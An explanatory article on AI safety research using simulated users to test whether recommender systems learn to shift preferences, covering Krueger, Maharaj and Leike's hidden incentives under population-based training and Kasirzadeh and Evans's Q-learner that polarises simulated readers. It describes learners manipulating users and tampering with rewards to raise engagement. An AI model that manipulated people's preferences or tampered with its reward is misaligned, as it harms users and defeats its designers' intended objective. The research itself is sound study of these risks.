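# Simulated Users Built to Study How Recommender Systems Shift Preferences

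## Why study preference shift with simulated users?

A recommender system is software that chooses what a person sees next on a news site, video service or social network. Companies mostly build these systems to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. What people read and watch also changes what they like and believe, so recommenders contribute to these changes. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups of AI safety researchers asked whether a recommender that learns from experience would learn to exploit this by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They tested learning algorithms in small simulations rather than on people, using simulated users whose preferences change by a rule in the code.

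*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a news site that scores its recommender on how well it predicts each visitor's clicks. The score can go up because the predictions improve, or because the visitors become easier to predict, say because their interests have narrowed to one topic or because people with unpredictable tastes have left. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the visitors as a form of cheating, since the system has altered the task instead of solving it. But the score is the same either way, because it measures only accuracy and not how the system achieved it. It is very hard to write a score that rewards accuracy only when the system reaches it in the intended way.

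### How a recommender learns

At each step, the recommender offers an item or a short list of items (a "slate"), the user responds, and the system records the response. The recommender policy is the rule that chooses the next offer based on everything observed so far.

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, lay out the usual formulation for news and social media, which has five parts. The state is what the system has on record at a given moment, for instance a table of one user's recent clicks by category and by time window (the last hour, six hours, day). The action is the item or slate it shows. The reward is a number computed from the user's response, often just 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The transition function gives the probability of each possible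 next state after a given action. That is where the user comes in, because the user's reactions decide what the next state will be. Last comes the discount factor, γ, which sets how much a future reward counts today. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

In myopic training, γ is 0 and the learner maximises only the next response. Long-horizon training sets γ near 1, so the learner maximises the total response over many steps. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, described long-horizon training as a growing trend, with YouTube and Meta among the companies behind it.

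A small calculation shows why the difference matters here. Borrow a contrast from Carroll and colleagues, dry journalism against sensationalised news, and make up some numbers. A reader clicks on 50% of the dry articles she sees and 30% of the sensational ones. Each sensational article she sees, however, adds ten percentage points to her chance of clicking on the next one, up to a ceiling of 90%. Over ten steps, the expected (discounted) clicks from two very simple policies are:

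| Discount factor γ | Dry article every time | Sensational article every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The reader is the same in every row. When future results are weighted heavily enough, the recommender does better by showing her things she doesn't much like yet, because she will come to like them.

Myopic systems can still shift users' preferences in systematic and unwelcome ways. If the same reader starts at 60% for sensational news instead of 30%, a myopic system will show it to her from the first step, and her taste for it will still climb to the maximum, even though nothing in the training rewarded that change. Carroll and colleagues make this point against proposals to solve the problem by keeping recommenders myopic. Myopic training is only supposed to remove the incentive to accept a worse response now in exchange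 for better ones later, and Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to zero does not always remove it.

### Shifts that the system causes itself

Much of machine learning theory assumes that every example is an independent draw from one fixed source, so a system's outputs don't affect the data it receives later. A recommender violates this assumption. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in the data a learning system receives caused by the system's own outputs. If a crash-prediction system learns from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its data have shifted, but this is not ADS because the system did not cause the snow.

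ADS isn't always bad. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the data changes because people are safer. Krueger and colleagues also cite a medical case in which the shift could be harmful. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on that prediction and treated them less aggressively, the prediction would have become false and patients would have been harmed.

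ADS takes two forms in a recommender, where *x* is the user who visits and *y* is what that user clicks on. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of people using the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and if the extreme readers are more predictable, its predictions become more accurate. Concept shift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), what a given user clicks on. For this form, Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which people who have already seen a fake news story rate it as more accurate.

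A site's click statistics might look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot if the worry is manipulation. Through covariate shift alone, a site could end up with an audience entirely of extremists without having changed anybody's mind. Carroll and colleagues study only changes within the person, and use "induced preference shift" to mean a change in what a user wants that results from using a particular recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower term, "user tampering", for when a recommender changes preferences or opinions to get more engagement later.

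### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A system could gain from shifting its users' preferences without learning to do so. Krueger and colleagues draw this distinction with three definitions. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance would produce it, and hidden otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

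A recommender has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict users whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm may never find this incentive, because the effect on the audience comes too late to enter the score it learns from. An outer procedure that trains several copies of the recommender side by side, and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, does respond to changes in the audience. Adding this procedure can therefore reveal the incentive without any change to how the recommender is scored. Even then, the recommender might not learn to drive users away, because working out which articles do so may be too difficult, or other gains may be easier.

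A recommender may also change people's preferences by accident, even after its incentive to change them is removed. It still has no incentive to keep them fixed, which Krueger and colleagues think is often right, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

These definitions are hard to apply in practice, since a learner may fail to manipulate anyone because the incentive was hidden from it, or because it was too weak, too briefly trained, or unlucky. In a large, messy setting, there is no good way to tell which. Krueger and colleagues therefore began with extremely simple environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

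### Why not use real data, or real people?

Companies have enormous logs of what their users clicked on, but these logs only record responses to items that the old policy showed. A new policy would show different items on the first day, and by the tenth day it would be showing them to people whom the earlier items had already changed. The logs contain no data on how those changed people would respond. Carroll and colleagues rule out static datasets as a test for this reason, although they use logged interactions (from simulated users, in their experiments) to train a model that predicts how users would respond.

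Logs also don't record preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet an article on federal politics would probably interest Alice more. In a simulation, preferences are variables in a program, so the experimenter can read their true values at every step while the recommender receives only the clicks. The experimenter can then measure exactly how far a policy has shifted its users' preferences, and can check whether a method for estimating preferences gets them right.

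There is also an ethical objection, because testing whether an algorithm will learn to polarise real readers means letting it try. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that such experiments would obviously raise ethical questions, and Carroll and colleagues mention the cost and the risk of side effects in collecting data with unsafe policies. Less drastic experiments on real users do exist. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), online experiments capture real behaviour, but platform policies restrict them and they tend to be short, whereas simulations can follow hypothetical scenarios over long periods but rest on assumptions.

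Another advantage of simulation is that a programmer can remove the effect of recommendations on preferences, which no field experiment could do. This allows the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced without that effect.

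A considerable drawback, though, is that the experimenters themselves build in the possibility of preference shift. They have to write the preference dynamics, the rule by which a simulated user's preferences change from one step to the next, and the choice model, which turns current preferences and the items on offer into a probability for each choice. Krueger and colleagues stress that ADS occurs in their news environment by construction. The experiment can show whether a given learner exploits it, and which changes in training make that more likely.

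### Where the studies came from

The idea that a recommender might learn to manipulate people is older than the experiments. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) treated the selection of a social network feed as a reinforcement learning problem and argued, without running an experiment, that existing technology was already enough for the learner to discover manipulative strategies. The paper compared the learner to a program that won an Atari boxing game by exploiting a flaw in the game's design, which let it trap its opponent in a corner, and suggested that people might have comparable flaws. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm that sells energy drinks to a tired student learns that it can sell more by disrupting the student's sleep.

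Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that for an algorithm built to maximise clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Russell argued that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm pushes people towards such views, and he named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

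Russell's passage makes two claims that need different support. The first is that the incentive exists, which follows fairly easily if tastes can move and some tastes are more predictable than others. The second is that deployed systems were already acting on it in 2019, which depends on magnitudes. The gain from changing people would have to be large enough to detect amid the noise in their behaviour, and to compete with the much easier gain from showing them what they already like. The passage includes no measurements for either comparison. Three years later, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

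The simulation studies took up the part of the argument that a computer could test. Their publication history is slightly tangled, since most of them appeared more than once:

- May 2019: Krueger (2019) presented *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, written with Maharaj, Shane Legg and Leike, at a safety workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. They asked whether meta-learning, the use of one learning process to tune another, can create a hidden incentive to shift the data.
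- September 2020: Krueger and colleagues released *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which asks the same of a simulated news recommender.
- September 2021: Kasirzadeh and Evans released the first version of their study, which some later papers cite as Evans and Kasirzadeh. It reached formal publication in August 2023, at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They asked whether a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would polarise simulated readers to win more clicks later.
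- September 2021: Carroll and colleagues published *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. The fuller version, with "Induced" added to the title, followed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. They asked whether designers can predict a recommender's effect on preferences before deploying it, and train it to avoid the unwanted effects.
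- April 2022: Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, asked whether a training objective can stop a system from using a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as a means to its ends. Delicate here means easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for.

Researchers have since built more of these models, with users who can respond in more ways. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends models that assumed users were passive and always influenced by recommended content. In its version, users sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Surveys suggest that real users make strategic choices of this kind.

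## How does the simulated news site of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike work, and what did it show?

Krueger and colleagues used an outer procedure called population-based training (PBT) to reveal hidden incentives without changing how a recommender is scored. Jaderberg and colleagues introduced PBT in 2017. Krueger and colleagues tried it on a simulated news site and on two much smaller problems, where its effect is easier to explain.

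### Population-based training

PBT runs one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, a population of learners trains side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. On the news site there are 20 recommenders, and each adjusts its parameters (the numbers in its network that determine its predictions) as the clicks come in. The outer loop acts at a fixed interval, here every ten steps:

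1. It ranks the 20 recommenders by accuracy.
2. It discards the worst four and fills their places with copies of the best four.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment.

The inner loop then runs for another ten steps, and the cycle repeats until the end of the run. Krueger and colleagues left out the random changes on the news site, so PBT doesn't tune any settings there. It only replaces recommenders that are doing badly with copies of those that are doing well.

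The inner loop is myopic. After a click, it adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that the network would have given that click a higher probability. The outer loop doesn't look ahead either, but it compares recommenders whose audiences already differ because of what each one showed, and a recommender has higher accuracy when its audience is easier to predict.

In a made-up example, recommenders A and B both predict correctly 50% of the time for sports fans and 20% of the time for everybody else. A has been showing sports fans articles they like, so they have kept coming back and now make up 40% of its visitors, while they are still 10% of B's. A's overall accuracy is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%, and B's is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%. The outer loop therefore ranks A higher, although the two are equally accurate for each group.

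When PBT then copies A over B, it copies A's parameters but leaves B's visitors where they are, so the copy starts again with 10% sports fans. It will regain A's advantage only if A got its audience through a habit stored in its parameters rather than through luck. If the outer loop counts only the ten visits since the last round, chance alone moves a recommender's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so a nine-point advantage will often not show up in the ranking. Over many rounds, though, habits that produce an easier audience should tend to spread.

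PBT is a more powerful outer loop than most. Many other methods only adjust settings, while PBT copies whole networks, including their learned behavior, many times in a single run. Less powerful outer loops are common. A company runs one by hand when it tries several versions of a recommender on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the best figures, even if every version is myopic.

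### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues call their two small problems "unit tests", after the short checks programmers write for a single piece of code. In each one, a learner can do better later by doing worse now. A learner meant to be myopic passes if it ignores this option.

One test is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two numbers at every step without any input. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step instead of varying with variance σ². Error is measured as the squared difference, so guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error on the second number and removes σ² from the next step's expected error on the first. Over many steps, this strategy lowers the total error whenever σ² is more than 0.25.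 Learners almost never adopted it under ordinary training, because the benefit arrives one step too late to affect the adjustment made after the guess, but they often did when population-based training (PBT) was added.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
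|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by half a point, whatever it did last time, but cooperating raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore does better, receiving 0 per step compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. A myopic learner should still defect, which is the behaviour the designers want in this test.

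The learner used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, with the discount factor γ set to 0. It learned to defect on its own, but with PBT it often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large (up to 1,000 learners) and the outer loop acted often. A large population is more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative learner, and frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions in which cooperating has no immediate penalty, or brings an immediate gain, to distinguish a real tendency to cooperate from random drift.

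Cooperation also spread when the outer loop acted after every step and ranked the learners on that step's reward alone, so the outer loop's longer timescale can't fully explain the result. Defecting always gives a higher reward over one step, but cooperators seem to benefit from the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is probably receiving 0, while a habitual defector is receiving −1/2.

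Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate, with copying after every step. When one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while the copy earns 1/2 because it still benefits from the cooperation of the learner it replaced. If we apply the same rules by hand from there, both defectors earn −1/2 one step later, the worst scores in the population, and PBT starts to replace them. After five rounds of copying, all five learners cooperate again.

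Two further experiments separated the explanations. In one, a second copy of REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over each interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer timescale is enough by itself to produce cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop, and γ was again 0. It used Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward for each action. The learner takes the action with the higher average 90 per cent of the time and picks at random the other 10 per cent. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats itself rarely encounters the half of the table where its move differs from the previous one, so its average for cooperating rises towards 0 and its average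 for defecting falls towards −1/2.

In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time. In those runs both averages hovered around −0.07, so neither action had a clear advantage, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and set the previous move to "cooperate". Without this preparation, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with γ at 0 can fail this way, but not how often it would in practice.

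### The rules of the news site

The news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. For each user type *x*, the program stores a loyalty *g*ₓ, which determines how often that type visits, and ten interests *W*ₓ,ᵧ, one for each article type *y*. Loyalties start close to zero, so the ten types begin with roughly equal shares of the traffic. One visitor arrives per step, and the step goes like this:

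1. The program draws the visitor's type at random. The probability of type *x* is exp(*g*ₓ) divided by the sum of exp(*g*) over all ten types. (This way of turning scores into probabilities is known as a softmax.)
2. The recommender, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, receives the visitor's type and gives a probability for each type of article. It draws one article type from these probabilities, *ŷ*, and puts it in the top position.
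3. The visitor clicks on an article. The probability of type *y* is exp(*W*ₓ,ᵧ) divided by the sum of exp(*W*) over that visitor's ten interests.
4. The recommender adjusts its parameters to predict that click better.
5. The visitor type's loyalty changes: new *g*ₓ = *g*ₓ + α₁ × *W*ₓ,ŷ, with α₁ = 0.03.
6. Its interest in the top article grows: new *W*ₓ,ŷ = *W*ₓ,ŷ + α₂, with α₂ = 0.003. The program then divides all ten interests by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that together they always have length 1.

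The loyalty rule represents self-selection, people's tendency to return to outlets that offer what interests them and leave those that don't. It produces covariate shift, a change in who visits. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect and produces concept shift, a change in what a given type of visitor clicks on. Krueger and colleagues describe the environment as an extremely crude picture of reality.

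A visitor's click depends only on the interests she arrived with, so the top article can influence only later visits. Clicking has no effect on the user, since an article in the top position raises interest whether or not anybody reads it. Users never get bored or annoyed. Changes apply to a whole type of user at once, as if one reader's visit altered the tastes of everybody like her.

### One visit, and then a hundred

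Krueger and colleagues don't give the starting interests, so this example uses a user type that is equally interested in all ten topics. The vector of interests has length 1, so each interest is 0.3162. A visitor of this type arrives, and the recommender puts politics on top.

Loyalty goes up by 0.03 × 0.3162, or about 0.0095. Interest in politics goes from 0.3162 to 0.3192, which gives the vector of ten interests a length of 1.00095. Dividing each interest by that length gives 0.3189 for politics and 0.3159 for each of the other nine. The chance that the next visitor of this type will click on politics rises from 10% to 10.03%.

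These tiny changes accumulate. Suppose the type visits 100 times and sees politics on top each time, while the other nine types' loyalties don't change. Its interest in politics rises to about 0.56, and its loyalty grows by about 1.3. Its share of the traffic rises from 10% to about 29%, but its chance of clicking on politics rises only from 10% to about 13%. At these rates, the recommender changes the mix of visitors much faster than it changes their interests.

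A type that is already interested only in politics gains more. Its interest is 1, so each visit adds the full 0.03, and 100 visits add 3. That multiplies its weight in the draw by e³, or about 20, and raises its share from 10% to 69%.

This growth compounds, because a type that visits more often has more opportunities to become loyal. If all interests start at zero or above, the rules never lower anyone's loyalty, but the site can still drive one type away by pleasing another more. The second type's loyalty then grows faster, and the first type's share of visits can shrink to almost nothing.

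### What happened in the trials

The simulation's rules make the audience shift with or without population-based training (PBT), so the trials measured how much difference PBT makes. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, in pairs that shared a random seed. Every trial had a population of 20 recommenders, with the same network and the same measure of accuracy.

They measured the change in the audience with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mix of user types matches the starting mix and grows as the two diverge. They measured the change in interests with the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between a type's current and original interests. By this second measure, the evenly interested type above has moved by about 0.04 after its 100 political recommendations, compared with 0.68 if it ended up caring only about politics.

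With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. In a typical run, the audience collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulations long enough to reach this state to check that the extra shift under PBT wasn't temporary. The pattern held for other settings as long as the audience started out roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

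Faster learning could explain some of this without any exploitation. An accurate recommender more often shows people what they already like, which builds loyalty, so anything that speeds up learning might also speed up the shift. Krueger and colleagues therefore plotted shift against accuracy. At low accuracies, the recommenders trained with PBT caused less shift than the others, and they caused more only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals.

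The pattern may instead come from the way the plot averages over all the steps of a run, since shift builds up over time. Recommenders with PBT pass through the low accuracies early, when little shift has built up, and then spend much of the run at high accuracy while the shift keeps growing. Recommenders without PBT pass through the low accuracies later and spend less time at high accuracy. That alone could make recommenders with PBT show less shift at low accuracy and more at high accuracy, even if none had learned to make its audience easier to predict. A better test would rank all the recommenders on one shared audience, so that none could gain from having made its own easier, and check whether the extra shift went away. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, removes the same advantage by rotating recommenders among the audiences. It worked in the unit tests but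 not on the news site.

In the doctoral thesis *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning*, Maharaj (2022) writes that the unit tests correctly identify the algorithms that cause ADS on the news site. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a single comparison, in which plain training passed the tests and caused less shift than training with PBT, which failed them. Both kinds of training caused some shift. Q-learning, the more surprising failure, was not tried on the news site.

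The thesis also describes a case of ADS that the designers wanted. Maharaj worked on a phone app that estimated each user's risk of spreading Covid-19, using a predictor trained on a simulated epidemic. If the app works, it prevents infections, so the pattern of cases changes from the one the predictor was trained on. The team accepted this shift and retrained the predictor in several rounds.

### An accuracy that the equations rule out

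The reported accuracies don't fit the printed equations. Since a type's ten interests always have length 1, the most one-sided type possible has an interest of 1 in one kind of article and 0 in the other nine. The chance that it clicks on its favourite is

e¹ / (e¹ + 9e⁰) = 2.718 / 11.718 ≈ 23%.

Negative interests would raise this ceiling only to 24%. A recommender can't predict clicks correctly more often than visitors make their most likely click, except by luck over a short stretch. Accuracy should therefore not stay above 24%, but the published results exceed 60%, and the conclusion about strong recommenders depends entirely on that range.

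The speed of the collapse is also hard to reproduce. With one visitor per step, a type that gained the maximum loyalty on every visit while the other nine gained none would still need about 440 steps on average to reach 90% of the traffic. That just about counts as a few hundred, but real runs should be much slower, because an untrained recommender picks articles more or less at random and the other types gain loyalty too.

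The code may have differed from the equations. An accuracy of 60% would be possible if the program multiplied the interests by 2.6 or more before turning them into click probabilities. The program might also have counted a prediction as correct when it matched the visitor's favourite type of article rather than the actual click, or served several visitors per step. The discrepancy is unresolved because Krueger and colleagues posted only one version of the paper, in September 2020, and Maharaj's thesis reprints the main results without the equations.

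It probably doesn't overturn the comparison between training with and without PBT, since both groups presumably ran on the same code. But it matters to anyone who wants to build on the environment, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later did to test their own remedy. On a site that followed the printed rules, a recommender guessing at random would be right 10% of the time, and one with perfect knowledge of the most predictable audience possible would be right 24% of the time. A recommender would have much less to gain from a more predictable audience, and an outer loop that ranked recommenders on a few visits at a time would have trouble detecting the gain.

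## How does a recommender learn to polarise simulated readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study?

Krueger and colleagues' recommenders were myopic, and only an outer procedure rewarded them for changing their audience. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead gave their recommender a long horizon from the start. It shows political articles to one simulated reader at a time and learns to maximise her clicks over 30 recommendations. Before running it, they used a diagram to trace how a recommender could gain from changing its readers' opinions.

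### Tracing the incentive on a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a chart of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are the other relevant variables. A dashed arrow into a square shows information the system has when it makes that decision.

The obvious diagram for a recommender has a click record, an article and a reward at each step. The system uses the record to pick an article, the reader's response changes the record, and that change determines the reward. In this diagram, the system can influence only things its designers want it to influence.

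Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this diagram leaves out a cause. Alice and Bob, the two students with identical records, are not equally likely to click on an article about federal politics, because their interests differ. The diagram can't account for this, since it treats the record and the next article as the only causes of what happens next. So they add a circle at each step for the reader's preferences, opinions and interests, which they call θ. An arrow runs from θ to the next record, because opinions affect clicks, and another runs from each article to the next θ, because what people read affects their opinions.

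The new diagram contains a route from decision to reward that the old one lacked:

article now → opinions at the next step → response to the next article → reward for the next article

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supplied the theory behind this reading of the diagram. They say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

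E[U with X as decision *d* would have made it] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and *d* is some decision the system could have taken. The left-hand side changes X and its consequences, but leaves the system's actual decision in place. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. One of their own examples is a recommender that can reach its clicks through its users' opinions.

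This condition can be met even when polarising a reader would reduce clicks. Suppose a recommender has two articles left to show to a left-wing reader, who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose seeing a right-wing article would raise her 40% to 42.2%, the average effect in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The best plan is to show her two left-wing articles, for 0.8 expected clicks. If she still saw those two articles but had the opinions that a right-wing article would have given her, the total would be 0.4 + 0.422 = 0.822. That differs from 0.8, so the incentive exists by definition. But the only way to give her those opinions is to show her the right-wing article, and that plan yields only 0.1 + 0.422 = 0.522. Under the stricter standard of Krueger and colleagues, there is no incentive to polarise her, because doing so would lower performance.

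Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the condition that the recommender must have an *instrumental goal* to influence opinions in some direction, meaning that it can do so and that doing so raises its expected reward. They call user tampering "learnable" when the recommender has such a goal. Whether it has one depends on quantities that aren't in the diagram, which is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that there is one.

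### Tampering with the reader, not the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote about reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. In their main example, an agent in a grid is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Some tiles control whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent. The best strategy for an ordinary learner is to step on these tiles until both count in its favour, then push everything into the goal area. They suggested that social media algorithms might already do something similar, if they influence users' emotions to get more likes.

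Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with that classification and class user tampering as transition tampering instead. A recommender's reward function is code that counts a click as 1, and nothing the system shows to readers changes that code. Its recommendations change how readers respond, which is part of the transition function.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. One remedy for reward tampering is to make the agent evaluate every possible future with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function. A recommender built this way would still score futures by clicks, and would still rank those with polarised readers higher. The remedies that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose also assume that whatever needs protecting is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the next state. A reader's opinions can't be private, because they affect what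 she clicks on next, and a recommender needs a record of her clicks to plan ahead.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reward tampering depends on which part of the environment one regards as the reward function. Someone could regard the reader as that function, since she judges each article, and so call this reward tampering. The remedies would still fail, because her opinions would still affect her next click.

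### Five readers and thirty recommendations

In the simulation, the recommender picks each article from one of three sources, which are consistently left-wing, centrist or right-wing. The choice model is just a click probability for each source. There are five readers:

| Reader | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
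| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers. Its state is six counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each of the three sources and how many of those the reader clicked on. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

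The preference dynamics consist of one rule. When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. The same happens in reverse to right-wing readers. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule loosely on research into what happens when people see opposing views on social media, and they don't claim that it is accurate. They also capped the probabilities at 0.75, because a reader who clicks on everything from her own side seemed unrealistic. (The formula in their appendix has a cap of 1 instead.)

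Everything else about the readers is fixed. Centrist articles and articles from a reader's own side don't affect her. An opposing article affects her whether or not she clicks on it, but it never makes her like the other two sources less, and she never gets annoyed and leaves. Polarisation in this simulation therefore benefits the recommender, because it makes readers click more on one source without clicking less on the others.

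### How much polarising a reader is worth

Showing the strong-left reader left-wing articles every time yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Starting with one right-wing article yields 0.1 + 29 × 0.4 × *f*, where *f* is the polarisation factor. That is more than 12 if *f* is above 11.9/11.6, or about 1.026. The average factor is comfortably above this, so at that factor the right-wing article increases total expected clicks.

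Longer runs of right-wing articles can pay much better. These totals assume the same factor every time, first at its average and then at its maximum:

| Plan for the strong-left reader | Expected clicks, *f* = 1.055 | Expected clicks, *f* = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 right-wing, then 29 left-wing | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| 7 right-wing, then 23 left-wing | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 | 15.4 |

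With a factor of 1.10, seven right-wing articles are enough to take her from 40% to the cap of 75%, and showing her more doesn't raise the percentage further. At the average factor, the best plan of this kind is to show her eleven, which gets about 23% more clicks than never polarising her. Raising the cap to 1 would only increase the best total here from 14.8 to 14.9.

The order and length of the session also matter. At the average factor, the first right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks and adds 0.022 to the expected clicks from each left-wing article that follows, so it takes at least 14 of those to make up the loss. A recommender should therefore polarise her early, and in a session of only ten recommendations it would have no reason to polarise her at all. The readers, the rule and the shape of the diagram would be the same in that shorter session, apart from the diagram's length.

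These plans assume that the recommender starts with information about what kind of reader it is serving. In the simulation, it has to infer this from the reader's clicks, which uses up some of the 30 recommendations.

### What the recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a table. For every state and every source, the table holds an estimate of the total reward from showing that source now and choosing well afterwards. After each response, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate a little towards

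reward just received + γ × best estimate in the new state

The second term lets the recommender learn to polarise. If left-wing articles do unusually well after a run of right-wing ones, the estimates for those later states rise. Over many sessions, the increase spreads back to the estimates for the choices that led to those states. Filling the table takes a lot of experience, because there are about 1.6 million possible click records before the last recommendation, each with three estimates.

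Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used Q-learning with a table, which provably converges to the optimal policy. Large recommenders would use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and might settle on a decent, harmless policy even if a better one based on tampering were available. The experiment therefore tests whether tampering earns more reward, not whether a commercial system would discover it.

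The proof doesn't quite cover this case, though, because it assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A click record doesn't satisfy that assumption because, as Alice and Bob show, two readers with the same six counts can have different tastes. The learned policy may be close to optimal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Each training session paired the recommender with one of the five readers at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 test sessions with each reader. The learned policy had three phases for all four partisan readers. With left-wing readers, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles,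 which by then they clicked on more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing readers.

The centrist reader is a built-in control because no article can polarise her. The recommender showed her articles roughly in proportion to her initial tastes, without a polarising phase, so it doesn't simply show everyone unpopular articles in the second quarter. The control is limited because her tastes also differ from the partisans', and a recommender might treat her differently for that reason alone. Proportional treatment also doesn't maximise her clicks, since a 25/50/25 mix would get 9 clicks and showing her only centrist articles would get 12. The averages probably include sessions in which her early clicks looked like a partisan's.

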